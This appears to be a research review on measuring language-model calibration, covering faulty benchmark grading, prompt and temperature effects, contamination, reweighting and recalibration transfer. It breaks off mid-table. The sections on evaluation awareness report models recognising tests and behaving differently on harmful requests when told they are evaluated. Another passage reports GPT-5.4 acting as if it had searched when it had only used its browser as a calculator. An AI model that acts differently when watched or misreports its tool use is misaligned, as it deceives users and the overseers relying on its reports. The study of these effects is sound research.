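An agent can look overconfident because the grader is wrong. In a July 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. Its review with investigator agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Many of the faulty tests reject working code, for example because it doesn't follow a detail missing from the task description.

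As an illustration, suppose that 30% of the tasks reject every correct solution, and that these tasks are no harder or easier than the others. Then

measured success = (1 − 0.30) · true success

GPT-5.2-Codex's measured success rate of 35% would mean a true success rate of 50%. Its mean estimate of success after the work was 73%, so its overconfidence would fall from 38 percentage points to 23. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's would fall from 55 points to 46, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 34 to 22.

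The real correction is probably smaller. If 30% of the tasks rejected every solution, no model could pass more than 70%, but the best model passes 80.3%, so at least a third of the broken tasks must have accepted its solutions. Some of those solutions may have been copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis caught some models copying answers from the projects' records of past changes. A copied answer can pass a test that rejects other working code.

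Other faults make agents look less overconfident than they are. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose an agent really solves 40 of 100 tasks, but the tests for 15 tasks reject every solution and the tests for another 10 accept every solution. If the agent solves 40% of the remaining 75, it passes those 30 tasks and the 10 that accept everything. Its measured success rate is 40%, which is correct even though a quarter of the tasks are broken.

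Faulty grading explains less of the agents' poor discrimination. An agent with perfect self-knowledge that solves half its tasks would give those 100% confidence and the rest 0%. If the grading rejected every correct solution on 30% of the tasks, the agent would look 15 points overconfident, but its AUROC would still be .88. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC after an ordinary review was .58, and correcting for the same fault would raise it only to about .60. Most of its difficulty in telling good patches from bad ones must have another cause.

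The problem affects more than one benchmark. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after finding that SWE-bench Verified, the source of Barkan and colleagues' long tasks, had become increasingly contaminated. OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation, and notes that SWE-bench Verified's tasks had similar faults. Researchers also don't always agree on what counts as correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* cites earlier work in which the choice of grading rule substantially changed which method of measuring confidence performed best.

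### Users' requests, clinical cases and forecasts

None of these studies measured calibration on a random sample of users' requests or compared quiz questions with work-like tasks while keeping the model, prompt and difficulty the same. Suvarna and colleagues came closest to such a comparison, but both of their benchmarks are work-like. It is therefore still unclear whether models are worse calibrated on work than on quizzes.

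Quiz questions can produce gaps between confidence and accuracy as large as those on coding tasks, so large gaps on coding tasks alone do not show how the type of task affects calibration. GPT-4o was 50 points overconfident on puzzles from a law school entrance test, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro was on its finished patches. Similarly, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that several models with reasonable accuracy on the study's multiple-choice questions still scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting calibrated confidence.

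Real requests are hard to use in calibration tests because many have no single right answer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues checked 1,000 real conversations in which users wanted knowledge about software. Only 17.11% had one stable answer that the researchers could support with evidence. A test restricted to such requests would represent them well but leave out most of what users ask. To include the others, researchers would need a different way to decide whether the model had succeeded, such as expert review or checking whether the user's problem went away.

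The studies also did not test models on a sample of patients' cases. Such a sample would have its own grading problem, since doctors often confirm a diagnosis only for the patients they choose to test.

These studies also did not test forecasts of future events, which would avoid some of these problems because they can be graded against what happens. The choice of questions would still matter. A forecasting contest may favour events that could easily go either way, whereas a company that wants to predict delays needs a forecast for every shipment, including the many that are almost certain to arrive on time.

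## Prompt format, memorised items and recognition of tests

Suppose a company tests a model on a random sample of its customers' real questions. The model's calibration on the test could still differ from its calibration in use, even though the tasks match. The company asks for a confidence figure in the test, which customers rarely do, and it may run the model with different settings from those customers use. The model may also have seen some of the questions in training, or recognise that it is being tested.

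### Asking for confidence

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the prompt matters when the answers stay the same. They tested five small open models on four question sets, giving 20 combinations. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answers, stated confidence and grading fixed, and calculated the token probability of each answer after different prompts.

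| Prompt before the answer | Mean token probability | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and "Answer:" | 15% | .309 | .568 |
| The original request for a guess and its probability | 73% | .308 | .757 |

The mean ECE is almost the same in both rows, but the errors are mostly in opposite directions. Token probability was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original request. The answers were identical, so the average rise of 58 percentage points in measured overconfidence came from changing the prompt.

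Which prompt looks better therefore depends on how hard the tasks are. Token probability was better calibrated after the original request in eight of the ten combinations where models got more than half the questions right, and in none where they got fewer than half right. A tester could reverse the conclusion by removing the easy questions, without changing either prompt.

The prompt also affects whether stated confidence or token probability looks better calibrated. Changing the prompt moved the difference in ECE between them by .287 on average, about as much as its original size of .304, and changed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the change in AUROC came from adding an instruction that asks only for a short guess and doesn't mention confidence. This is probably because a model may answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a short answer an improbable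 wording even when it is right. When the models had to pick a letter from a list of options, ECE shifted by .057 or less for four of the five models.

Stated confidence may be less sensitive to small changes in wording. *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of .84 to .88 between the confidence figures that two versions of the request produced from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. But a correlation, like AUROC, stays the same if every figure rises or falls by the same amount, and such a shift would change measured overconfidence.

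The surrounding conversation also affects a model's confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), short user remarks expressing criticism, approval or indifference raised stated confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models were more confident in the same partial reasoning when the prompt contained additional context. Benchmark questions usually lack the remarks and additional context that are common in real conversations.

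Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may be unlike normal use. Most users see confidence only in wording such as "probably", or in an agent's decision to go ahead, ask a question or stop. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prompts models to choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and gives the range of probabilities that each phrase covers. A user who reads "likely" in an ordinary reply isn't told what range it covers.

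A model's decisions can also differ from its stated confidence. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline coding contracts, and a test that recorded only its stated percentages would have missed most of that change.

Another way to measure confidence without asking the model to state it is to check how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this agreement with stated confidence on 842 questions, of which models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the lower ECE after a correction, but largely because it stayed near the overall accuracy. Agreement between answers better separated right answers from wrong ones and had the better Brier score.

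### Inference settings

A company can run the same model on the same questions with different settings, and this can change its token probabilities. One such setting is temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely output. If an option has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T

new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

Suppose a model assigns two options probabilities of 60% and 40%. At temperature 0.5, these become 69% and 31%. The first option is still more likely, so the model's accuracy doesn't change if it always picks the likelier option, but its confidence rises by 9 percentage points.

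In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied how such changes affect conformal prediction. This method uses graded questions to turn a model's probabilities into a set of answers that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. With 99 graded questions, for example, a tester can rank the probabilities the model gave to the right answers from highest to lowest and take the 90th as a cut-off. For each new question, the set includes every option with a probability at or above that cut-off.

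The guarantee depends on the new probabilities coming from the same process as the old ones. In the two-option example, a cut-off of 35% chosen at temperature 1 would include both options in the set. At temperature 0.5, the same cut-off would include only the first, so the set would miss the right answer whenever the second option was correct.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models in 12 settings, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. Their most striking result comes from MMLU-Pro, with the models running at temperature 0.5 in nf4, a four-bit format. The sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when the researchers chose the cut-off in that same setting, but 63.9% when they chose it in the other 11. The average was 50.8% when they used the worst of those 11 settings for each model.

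The size of this fall partly reflects the choice of setting. Temperature 0.5 was the lowest they tried, so nine of the 11 mismatched cut-offs came from higher temperatures, where the probabilities are less extreme. When they kept nf4 but averaged over all four temperatures of use, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 84.2%. The original mismatch also reduced coverage less on other question sets, from 91.2% to 82.7% on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions) and from 90.1% to 86.3% on DBpedia-14 (text classification).

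These figures concern the models' internal probabilities. Temperature doesn't directly rescale a percentage a model writes, so stated confidence might change much less.

### Memorised questions

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large web collection used for training and classified 27.7% of MMLU's questions and 16.2% of MMLU-Pro's as contaminated. Contamination can raise accuracy a lot. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had trained three times on six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for a version with a similar amount of clean training.

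The effect of memorised questions on calibration depends on whether they raise confidence as much as accuracy. Suppose a model is 70% confident on new questions but gets 60% of them right, so it is 10 points overconfident. Suppose also that a quarter of the questions on a test come from its training data.

| Effect on the old questions | Accuracy on them | Confidence on them | Overconfidence on the whole test |
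|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls answers, but its confidence doesn't change | 95% | 70% | +1 point |
| The model recalls answers and its confidence rises to match | 95% | 95% | +8 points |
| The questions seem familiar, but the model doesn't recall answers | 60% | 95% | +16 points |

In every row, the model would still be overconfident by 10 points on a user's new questions. Contamination can therefore make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is in use, though it rarely lowers accuracy.

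Old and new questions may differ in more than whether a model has memorised them, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of memorisation on calibration. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on events after their training data ended. A model related to Mistral Small 3.2 earned the top score on only 20 of 252 such questions, while the original Mistral Small 3.2 declined to answer nearly all of those about 2025. The models lack the facts needed to answer these questions, so poor calibration on them wouldn't show that memorisation had made the models look better calibrated on older questions.

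*Excess Separability* (2026) points out a different problem, that easy questions tend to be short and formulaic and may appear online more often. It proposes matching exposed and unexposed questions on difficulty, measured with models that predate the benchmark or have verifiably clean training data.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids most of these problems by comparing the original wording of each question with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has memorised the wording should do better on the original. The comparison measures accuracy, so a study of calibration would also need the model's confidence in its answers to both versions.

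The closest evidence on self-knowledge comes from *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025). The researchers asked four models to invent science, technology, engineering and medical tasks that they were confident they could do, and to confirm this in a second check. The researchers then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions and changed the numbers by about 15%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each classified 79% of the altered tasks as beyond their abilities, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%.

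Kale and Nadadur conclude that memorised solutions had inflated the models' estimates of their own abilities. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers inferred memorisation from the changed judgments and didn't measure it. The alterations may also have made some tasks inconsistent, and the researchers spot-checked only 10% of them. The model had also already judged every original task feasible in two checks, so any randomness in its judgments could only reduce the number of tasks it judged feasible. Testing the unaltered tasks with the final prompt too would show how much of the fall came from the alterations.

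### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was an evaluation. Every model did well above chance. AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, ranged from .76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to .89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

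Some of this success may come from the choice of transcripts. Agent work made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the test ones. A model that called every chat a test and all agent work real would have an AUROC of .60 from that distinction alone. The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 almost never classed attempts at a small version of SWE-bench as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind them, but usually did when asked about their origin.

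Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of test recognition without asking the models. In all six open models they studied, a simple probe of internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above .7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found weaker recognition across 37 open models. Of these, 24 performed above chance, and the best had an AUROC of .714.

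Several studies show that cues like these can change whether a model complies with a request. In Nayan and colleagues' experiments, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the prompt presented a request as hypothetical. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that telling models they were in a scored safety evaluation changed their behaviour more on harmful requests (13.8 points) than on benign ones (3.9). Neither result is evidence about calibration, because a model could refuse more requests under test conditions and still give 80% confidence to the same trivia answers.

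There is much less evidence on confidence. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, tested GPT-OSS-20B on 24 maths problems under two prompts. One said that someone would review its reasoning and asked for the steps, while the other asked only for a brief answer. The model made two confident errors under the first prompt and four under the second, at both levels of reasoning effort. With so few errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. The prompts also asked for answers of different lengths, and the researchers judged confidence from the model's wording rather than asking it for a figure. In a related experiment with Urdu test instructions, the difference reversed direction between the two levels of effort.

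### Whether a model should be less confident on a test

A model that expects trick questions should lower its confidence, much as the wine taster expects to be wrong more often when his colleague likes to pick odd bottles. Take the imaginary model from earlier that can't tell ordinary questions from misleading ones. It should say 80% in real use if one question in six is misleading there, and 60% on tests if half the questions are. When it thinks a question has probability t of coming from such a test, the right figure is

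confidence = 60% · t + 80% · (1 − t)

If the model recognises tests perfectly, it will be calibrated on tests and in real use. If it mistakes a customer's neatly formatted question for a test, it will state the 60% confidence that suits the test when its accuracy is 80%. The model should lower its confidence when it expects a test only if the test is harder than real use. If the test consists of unusually clear exam questions, the model should be more confident than usual.

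To find out whether models do this, researchers could ask the same questions with the same request for confidence and vary only a short note about where the questions came from. They could adapt the design in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, which uses five prompts that share a base sentence and differ only in the added note. One note mentions that the company logs responses, without mentioning evaluation, which helps separate the effect of being tested from that of being watched.

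A note telling a model that it is not being tested also needs careful wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produced a particular marker more often when its prompt mentioned an evaluation. A note saying that there was no evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but a note saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a model it has deployed.

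Adding only "this is a test" to a prompt would not show why any change occurred. Researchers should tell the model in some prompts that the questions are a random sample of customers' requests, and in others that they were chosen because models often get them wrong. If the model allows for trick questions, the second note should lower its confidence more than the word "test" alone does. Researchers should also ask the model to estimate how many answers it got right, because the students in Konstanz allowed for awkward questions in their estimated scores but not in their confidence in single answers.

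Evaluators need to measure accuracy under every note, because a model may reason more when a note suggests it is being tested. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was over 1,000 characters longer when the prompt said that someone would review it. If a note raised accuracy by 5 points and didn't change confidence, overconfidence would fall by 5 points even though the model was no more cautious.

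## Choosing test tasks and correcting for a mismatch

A tester who wants a representative sample first has to decide what it should represent, and that choice can change the result. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, report an experiment in which Austrian students judged which of two US cities had more residents. The cities were drawn at random from those with more than 200,000 residents for ten students, and from those with more than 400,000 for another ten.

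| Cities drawn from | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those above 200,000 | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| All those above 400,000 | 73.6% | 61.5% | +12.1 points |

Both samples were random, but only one group was overconfident. The students mostly picked the city they knew more about. When they had heard of only one city in a pair, that city was the larger one in 77% of pairs from the longer list and 69% of pairs from the shorter one. They probably felt more confident on the shorter list because they recognised more of its cities, even though recognition was a worse guide there. Each group had only ten students, but forty others, who judged pairs the experimenter had arranged, showed a similar difference.

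The same problem affects the German city questions. Among the 65 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, if only one city in a pair had a team in the top soccer league, it was the larger one 90% of the time. Among the 16 cities with more than 300,000, this was true only 65% of the time. A student who had learned the 90% figure would have been overconfident by 25 percentage points when using this cue on the largest cities. Hoffrage, who helped run the Konstanz experiments, acknowledges that the researchers did not know this when they designed the experiments.

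Hoffrage and Hertwig admit that they cannot say which reference class is right. A sample that represents the 83 largest German cities misrepresents both the 10 largest and the 500 largest. Psychologists need the class from which people learned their cues, which is hard to discover. Someone choosing an AI model has an easier problem, because she can start from the decision she has to make. If a hospital wants to know whether its staff can rely on a model's confidence, the task population is the questions the staff would ask the model.

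No single calibration score can serve every user of a general-purpose model. The hospital's result will not help a school or a software company that uses the same model. A developer could sample from everything its users ask, but the score would be an average over all of them and might not describe any one of them.

### Representative samples and stress tests

A representative sample supports claims about expected reliability, such as "when this model's stated confidence to our customers is 90%, its answer is right about 85% of the time". It is a poor way to look for rare errors, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1 million.

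Rare errors also barely affect an average. If a model gives 99% confidence to a wrong drug dose in one conversation out of 1,000, this adds only about 0.1 percentage points to its overconfidence, however much harm it does. Testers look for such errors with stress tests, using tasks that the model is likely to fail or where failure would do serious harm. A single well-checked example can show that a model can be confidently wrong about a dose. If the model passes, it has handled those particular tasks, which is useful to know when each one resembles a known danger.

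A stress test can't show how often the failures it finds happen in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models would misbehave after release, for example by deceiving a user about the use of a tool. One used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other used a random sample of recent conversations.

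They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Where both methods applied, the random sample correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases. The selected prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance. Both sets came from real users, so unrealistic prompts probably don't explain the difference.

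The study measured misbehaviour, not calibration. For GPT-5.4, predictions from the random sample were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better at detecting large changes.

Most organisations need both kinds of test. Dhami and colleagues want psychologists to use representative design more often, but they still advise deciding case by case when to use it.

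### Building tests from real use

Williams and colleagues' method could be adapted to measure calibration. They picked a random user message from past conversations, deleted everything after it, and had the new model write the next reply. A model then graded the reply for misbehaviour. A tester would instead grade the reply for correctness and ask the new model how confident it was. She could ask in a separate copy of the conversation, after the reply, so that the question could not affect the answer. Grading would be the main difficulty, as it is for any test built from real requests.

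Replayed conversations contain few of the signs that help models recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of runs from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Privacy limits which conversations a developer can sample. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information before analysing them. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface, so its results best represent the remaining conversations. A company that uses the model through the programming interface would be relying on a sample that contains no such requests.

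Even a good sample goes out of date. Rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than when the next model replaced it, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The dates of a sample therefore help define its task population.

Conditions can also differ when the tasks are the same. Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

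Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on a changing world. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives a new model the recorded tool results from a company's past investigations. This uses real work and costs little, but the records have no results for commands the earlier model never ran.

Williams and colleagues filled such gaps by having another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw one real and one simulated ending and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the judge may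 have missed flaws that another model would notice.

A calibration test would need the simulated results to be correct as well as plausible. If the simulator reports that broken code passed its tests, the agent has good reason to be confident, and the tester will wrongly count this as overconfidence.

Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a set of chats that users agreed to make public, with each of three models. The predicted rates of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it misses newer uses, but it still helped predict which of two models would misbehave more.

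A random sample of a few hundred conversations may include very few hard or high-stakes requests. A tester can get more of them by dividing the population into strata, such as easy and hard tasks, and drawing a set number at random from each. Brunswik thought that stratified and similar samples gave only a "primitive type" of coverage. But a tester who knows how common each stratum is in use can correct for drawing too many tasks from some strata and too few from others.

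### Reweighting a test

Suppose a model is 25 points overconfident on hard tasks and 7 points underconfident on easy ones. A test contains 80% hard tasks, so the model's overconfidence on it is

0.8 · 25 − 0.2 · 7 = +18.6 points

A company finds that only 20% of its own tasks are hard. To estimate overconfidence in its use, the tester replaces the test's shares with the company's:

reweighted overconfidence = Σ uₖ (cₖ − aₖ)

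where uₖ is the share of stratum k in use and cₖ − aₖ is the model's overconfidence on it. This gives

0.2 · 25 − 0.8 · 7 = −0.6 points

The average is now almost zero, but the model is no better calibrated than before. Employees still get answers that are 25 points overconfident on hard tasks and 7 points underconfident on easy ones. If the model's confidence differs enough between hard and easy tasks to put them in separate bins, ECE is 0.2 · 25 + 0.8 · 7 = 10.6 points. If they share a bin, the errors cancel in ECE too.

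The same thing can happen within a single subject. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined answers about computer security with corrected confidence scores between 70% and 80%. Mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which suggests almost perfect calibration. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning presented more than one answer as plausible, and 90.6% on the rest, although mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

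Reweighting also costs precision. Each task gets a weight vᵢ equal to its stratum's share in use divided by its share in the test. In the company's case, this is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a hard task and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for an easy one. A common rule of thumb for how much information is left is

effective number of tasks = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

On a test of 100 tasks, 80 have weight 0.25 and 20 have weight 4, so the effective number of tasks is 100² / 325, or about 31. Most of the estimate depends on the 20 easy tasks, and its margin of error is almost twice as wide as it would be for 100 tasks drawn at random from the company's use. If the tester had drawn 50 of each kind, the effective number would be about 74, and she would have enough tasks in each stratum to report on both. An even split is often a good choice for a test that several organisations will reweight.

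The correction works only under three assumptions.

The tester has to know what share of the tasks in use are hard. If 30% of the company's tasks are hard rather than 20%, the model's overconfidence on them is +2.6 points, not −0.6. She also has to sort the tasks by difficulty without looking at the answers she will use to measure overconfidence. Otherwise, tasks the model failed by bad luck will look hard.

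**The test and real use must overlap.** If a stratum makes up much of the company's work but the test contains none of it, reweighting can't correct for the mismatch.

**The correction assumes that the model behaves the same way within each stratum in the test and in use.** Suppose the test's hard tasks came from adversarial filtering, and the model is only 10 points overconfident on the hard tasks that the company's staff give it. The true figure for the company would then be −3.6 points. The assumption could also fail if the prompt differs or the model recognises the test.

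Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, show how a lack of overlap can go unnoticed. They asked 13 models for the probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight kinds of task such as mathematics, programming and summarising. They then used reweighting to adapt a correction fitted on one kind of task to another. The average Brier score was .362 both with and without the weights.

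Reweighting did not correct the mismatch because the wording of the questions almost always revealed which kind of task they came from, so there were hardly any similar tasks to give more weight to. In artificial data with enough overlap, the same method lowered the Brier score from .324 to .256. The effective number of tasks was 23.9 out of 24, but only because the weights were nearly equal after the researchers capped the largest ones. A high effective number therefore shows that reweighting has reduced precision very little, but not that it has corrected the mismatch.

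### When recalibration carries over

Recalibration changes a model's confidence figures, while reweighting changes the estimate of its calibration. For example, a tester might grade a set of answers, find that the model is right on 70% of those it gives 90% confidence, and from then on replace 90% with 70%. Doing this separately for each range of confidence is called histogram binning.

Other methods fit a smooth curve. Platt scaling adjusts the odds of being right, where a confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1:

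new odds = k · (old odds)^a

The tester chooses k and a to fit the graded answers. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets k to 1 and a to 1/T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% confidence becomes 75%.

All of these methods learn from a particular set of tasks. The model in the earlier example gives every answer 80% confidence. Recalibrating it on a test where half the items are misleading would lower that to 60%. In real use, where only one item in six is misleading, the model would then be 20 points underconfident.

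Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found an early example of this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether the models would answer it correctly. After training on TriviaQA, the larger models were very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions but often badly calibrated, and mostly underconfident, on other kinds of task. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, they predicted a low chance of answering correctly on almost every item.

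Training on four kinds of task, rather than on trivia alone, improved results on all four. For the 52-billion-parameter model, it cut the Brier score from .431 to .108 on LAMBADA and from .194 to .042 on arithmetic. The model trained only on trivia could already separate the arithmetic questions it could answer from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of .928, but it hadn't learned what probabilities to assign them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was in neither training set, the broader training changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

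More recent results show that how well recalibration transfers depends heavily on the pair of tasks. Fedorova and colleagues took confidence scores from Qwen3-8B on two sets of exam questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA). They used histogram binning to recalibrate the scores on each set, then tested each recalibration on all four sets. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

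| Recalibrated on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original scores) | .233 | .359 | .294 | .382 |
| MMLU | **.137** | .187 | .259 | .464 |
| MMLU-Pro | .142 | **.184** | .247 | .437 |
| TriviaQA | .195 | .255 | **.209** | .242 |
| PopQA | .439 | .461 | .319 | **.148** |

Recalibrating on a different set helped in seven of the twelve cases and hurt in the other five. The two exam sets were almost interchangeable. PopQA was the worst set to recalibrate on, even for TriviaQA, which also consists of short factual questions. This is probably because high scores on PopQA often accompanied wrong answers, so recalibration lowered high scores too much on the other sets.

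Fedorova and colleagues got better results by also using signs of uncertainty in the model's written reasoning, such as whether it guessed a fact or left a contradiction unresolved. Corrections based only on these signs improved on the original scores in eleven of the twelve cases. That makes sense if a guess is a warning sign on any subject, whereas a question set's average accuracy is a poor guide to other sets. But the experiment covered only one small model.

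Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that recalibrating on GSM8K helped on a harder set, GSMHard, while recalibrating on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence estimates based on a model's internal activity carried over between similar question sets, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

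Some failures that look like a mismatch between tasks may have another cause. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer. When the threshold came from another set of open-ended factual questions, the model declined every question in TriviaQA, and the paper concludes that the two sets are incompatible. But the model also declined every question when the threshold came from TriviaQA's own graded examples, so a mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

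Other studies are more encouraging. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) recalibrated the confidence that models express in words, using three question sets. A version of ECE fell on average for all nine combinations of training and test set. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained models with a reward that included the Brier score, and their calibration improved on both familiar and unfamiliar question sets. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, though it says calibration on unfamiliar tasks is still challenging. These studies tested transfer between benchmarks, so they provide weaker evidence about transfer from a benchmark to real use.

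The safest solution is to grade answers to a few tasks from the new population. Afrin and Shihab compared corrections fitted on 16 graded answers from the new population with corrections fitted on a different kind of task.

| Correction | Fitted on another kind of task | Fitted on 16 answers from the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | worse in 34% of cases | worse in 12% |
| Temperature scaling | worse in 13% of cases | worse in 9% |

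"Worse" here means a higher Brier score than the original confidence gave. Temperature scaling probably transfers better because it has no k, the part of Platt scaling that can shift all the figures towards the accuracy of the original tasks. The difference between 13% and 9% could easily be chance, because there are so few kinds of task and only 24 test items in each. The large gap for Platt scaling is less likely to be chance. In a further test with four stronger judge models, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks worsened the Brier score more often than not.

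Examining the new tasks and the model's confidence in them is no substitute for grading its answers. Suppose two companies send tasks that look identical, and the model is right on 25% of one company's tasks and 75% of the other's. Any single confidence figure it gives for both will be at least 25 points off for one of them. Afrin and Shihab use an example like this to prove that, without further assumptions, no method can use ungraded data to guarantee calibration on new tasks.

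### Calibration scores for every benchmark

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense proposed that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, and that leaderboards should add a column for it. They also want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in a paper, just like missing basic training settings. Most benchmarks already grade each answer as right or wrong, so researchers would only need to collect a confidence figure as well. For open-ended writing, which has many acceptable answers, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say researchers still need to work out what counts as correct and how to measure confidence.

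The proposal would make some useful comparisons routine. If two models answer the same questions under the same prompt with similar accuracy, a large difference in their calibration is informative even when the questions are unrepresentative. A developer could also use a fixed set of questions to check whether a new stage of training has worsened its model's calibration.

A list of calibration scores from different benchmarks would not show how far to trust a model in use. If a model had an ECE of 0.05 on one benchmark and 0.40 on another, a reader could not tell whether the model was poorly calibrated on the second benchmark's subject or whether that benchmark's questions had been adversarially filtered. Averaging the scores would make this worse, because the average would depend on which benchmarks the developer had included.

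Developers could also improve their scores without making their models more useful. A developer that recalibrated Qwen3-8B on PopQA could report a Brier score of .148 there, even though the same correction worsens the score on MMLU from .233 to .439. A low ECE is even easier to achieve. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) found that two standard recalibration methods tended to assign every answer a confidence close to the model's average accuracy. Their calibration error was low, but when the penalty for mistakes was moderate or high, a system that acted on these confidence scores declined every task.

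If benchmark builders adopt the proposal, they should publish the model's confidence and grade for every question as well as the score. Readers could then calculate AUROC, look for errors that cancel out, and reweight the results to match their own use. This would require a label for each question's subject and difficulty, but no further runs of the model.

A calibration report also needs enough detail for readers to judge whether the tasks resemble their own. The template below is filled in for an imaginary delivery company, using the model from the reweighting example. The company drew 200 questions from each stratum, so it can report both errors with reasonable precision.

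| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Task population | Questions that customers sent its chatbot in English from July to September 2026, excluding messages with attachments |
| Selection rule | 200 questions drawn at random from each of two strata, with none removed because of how a model answered |
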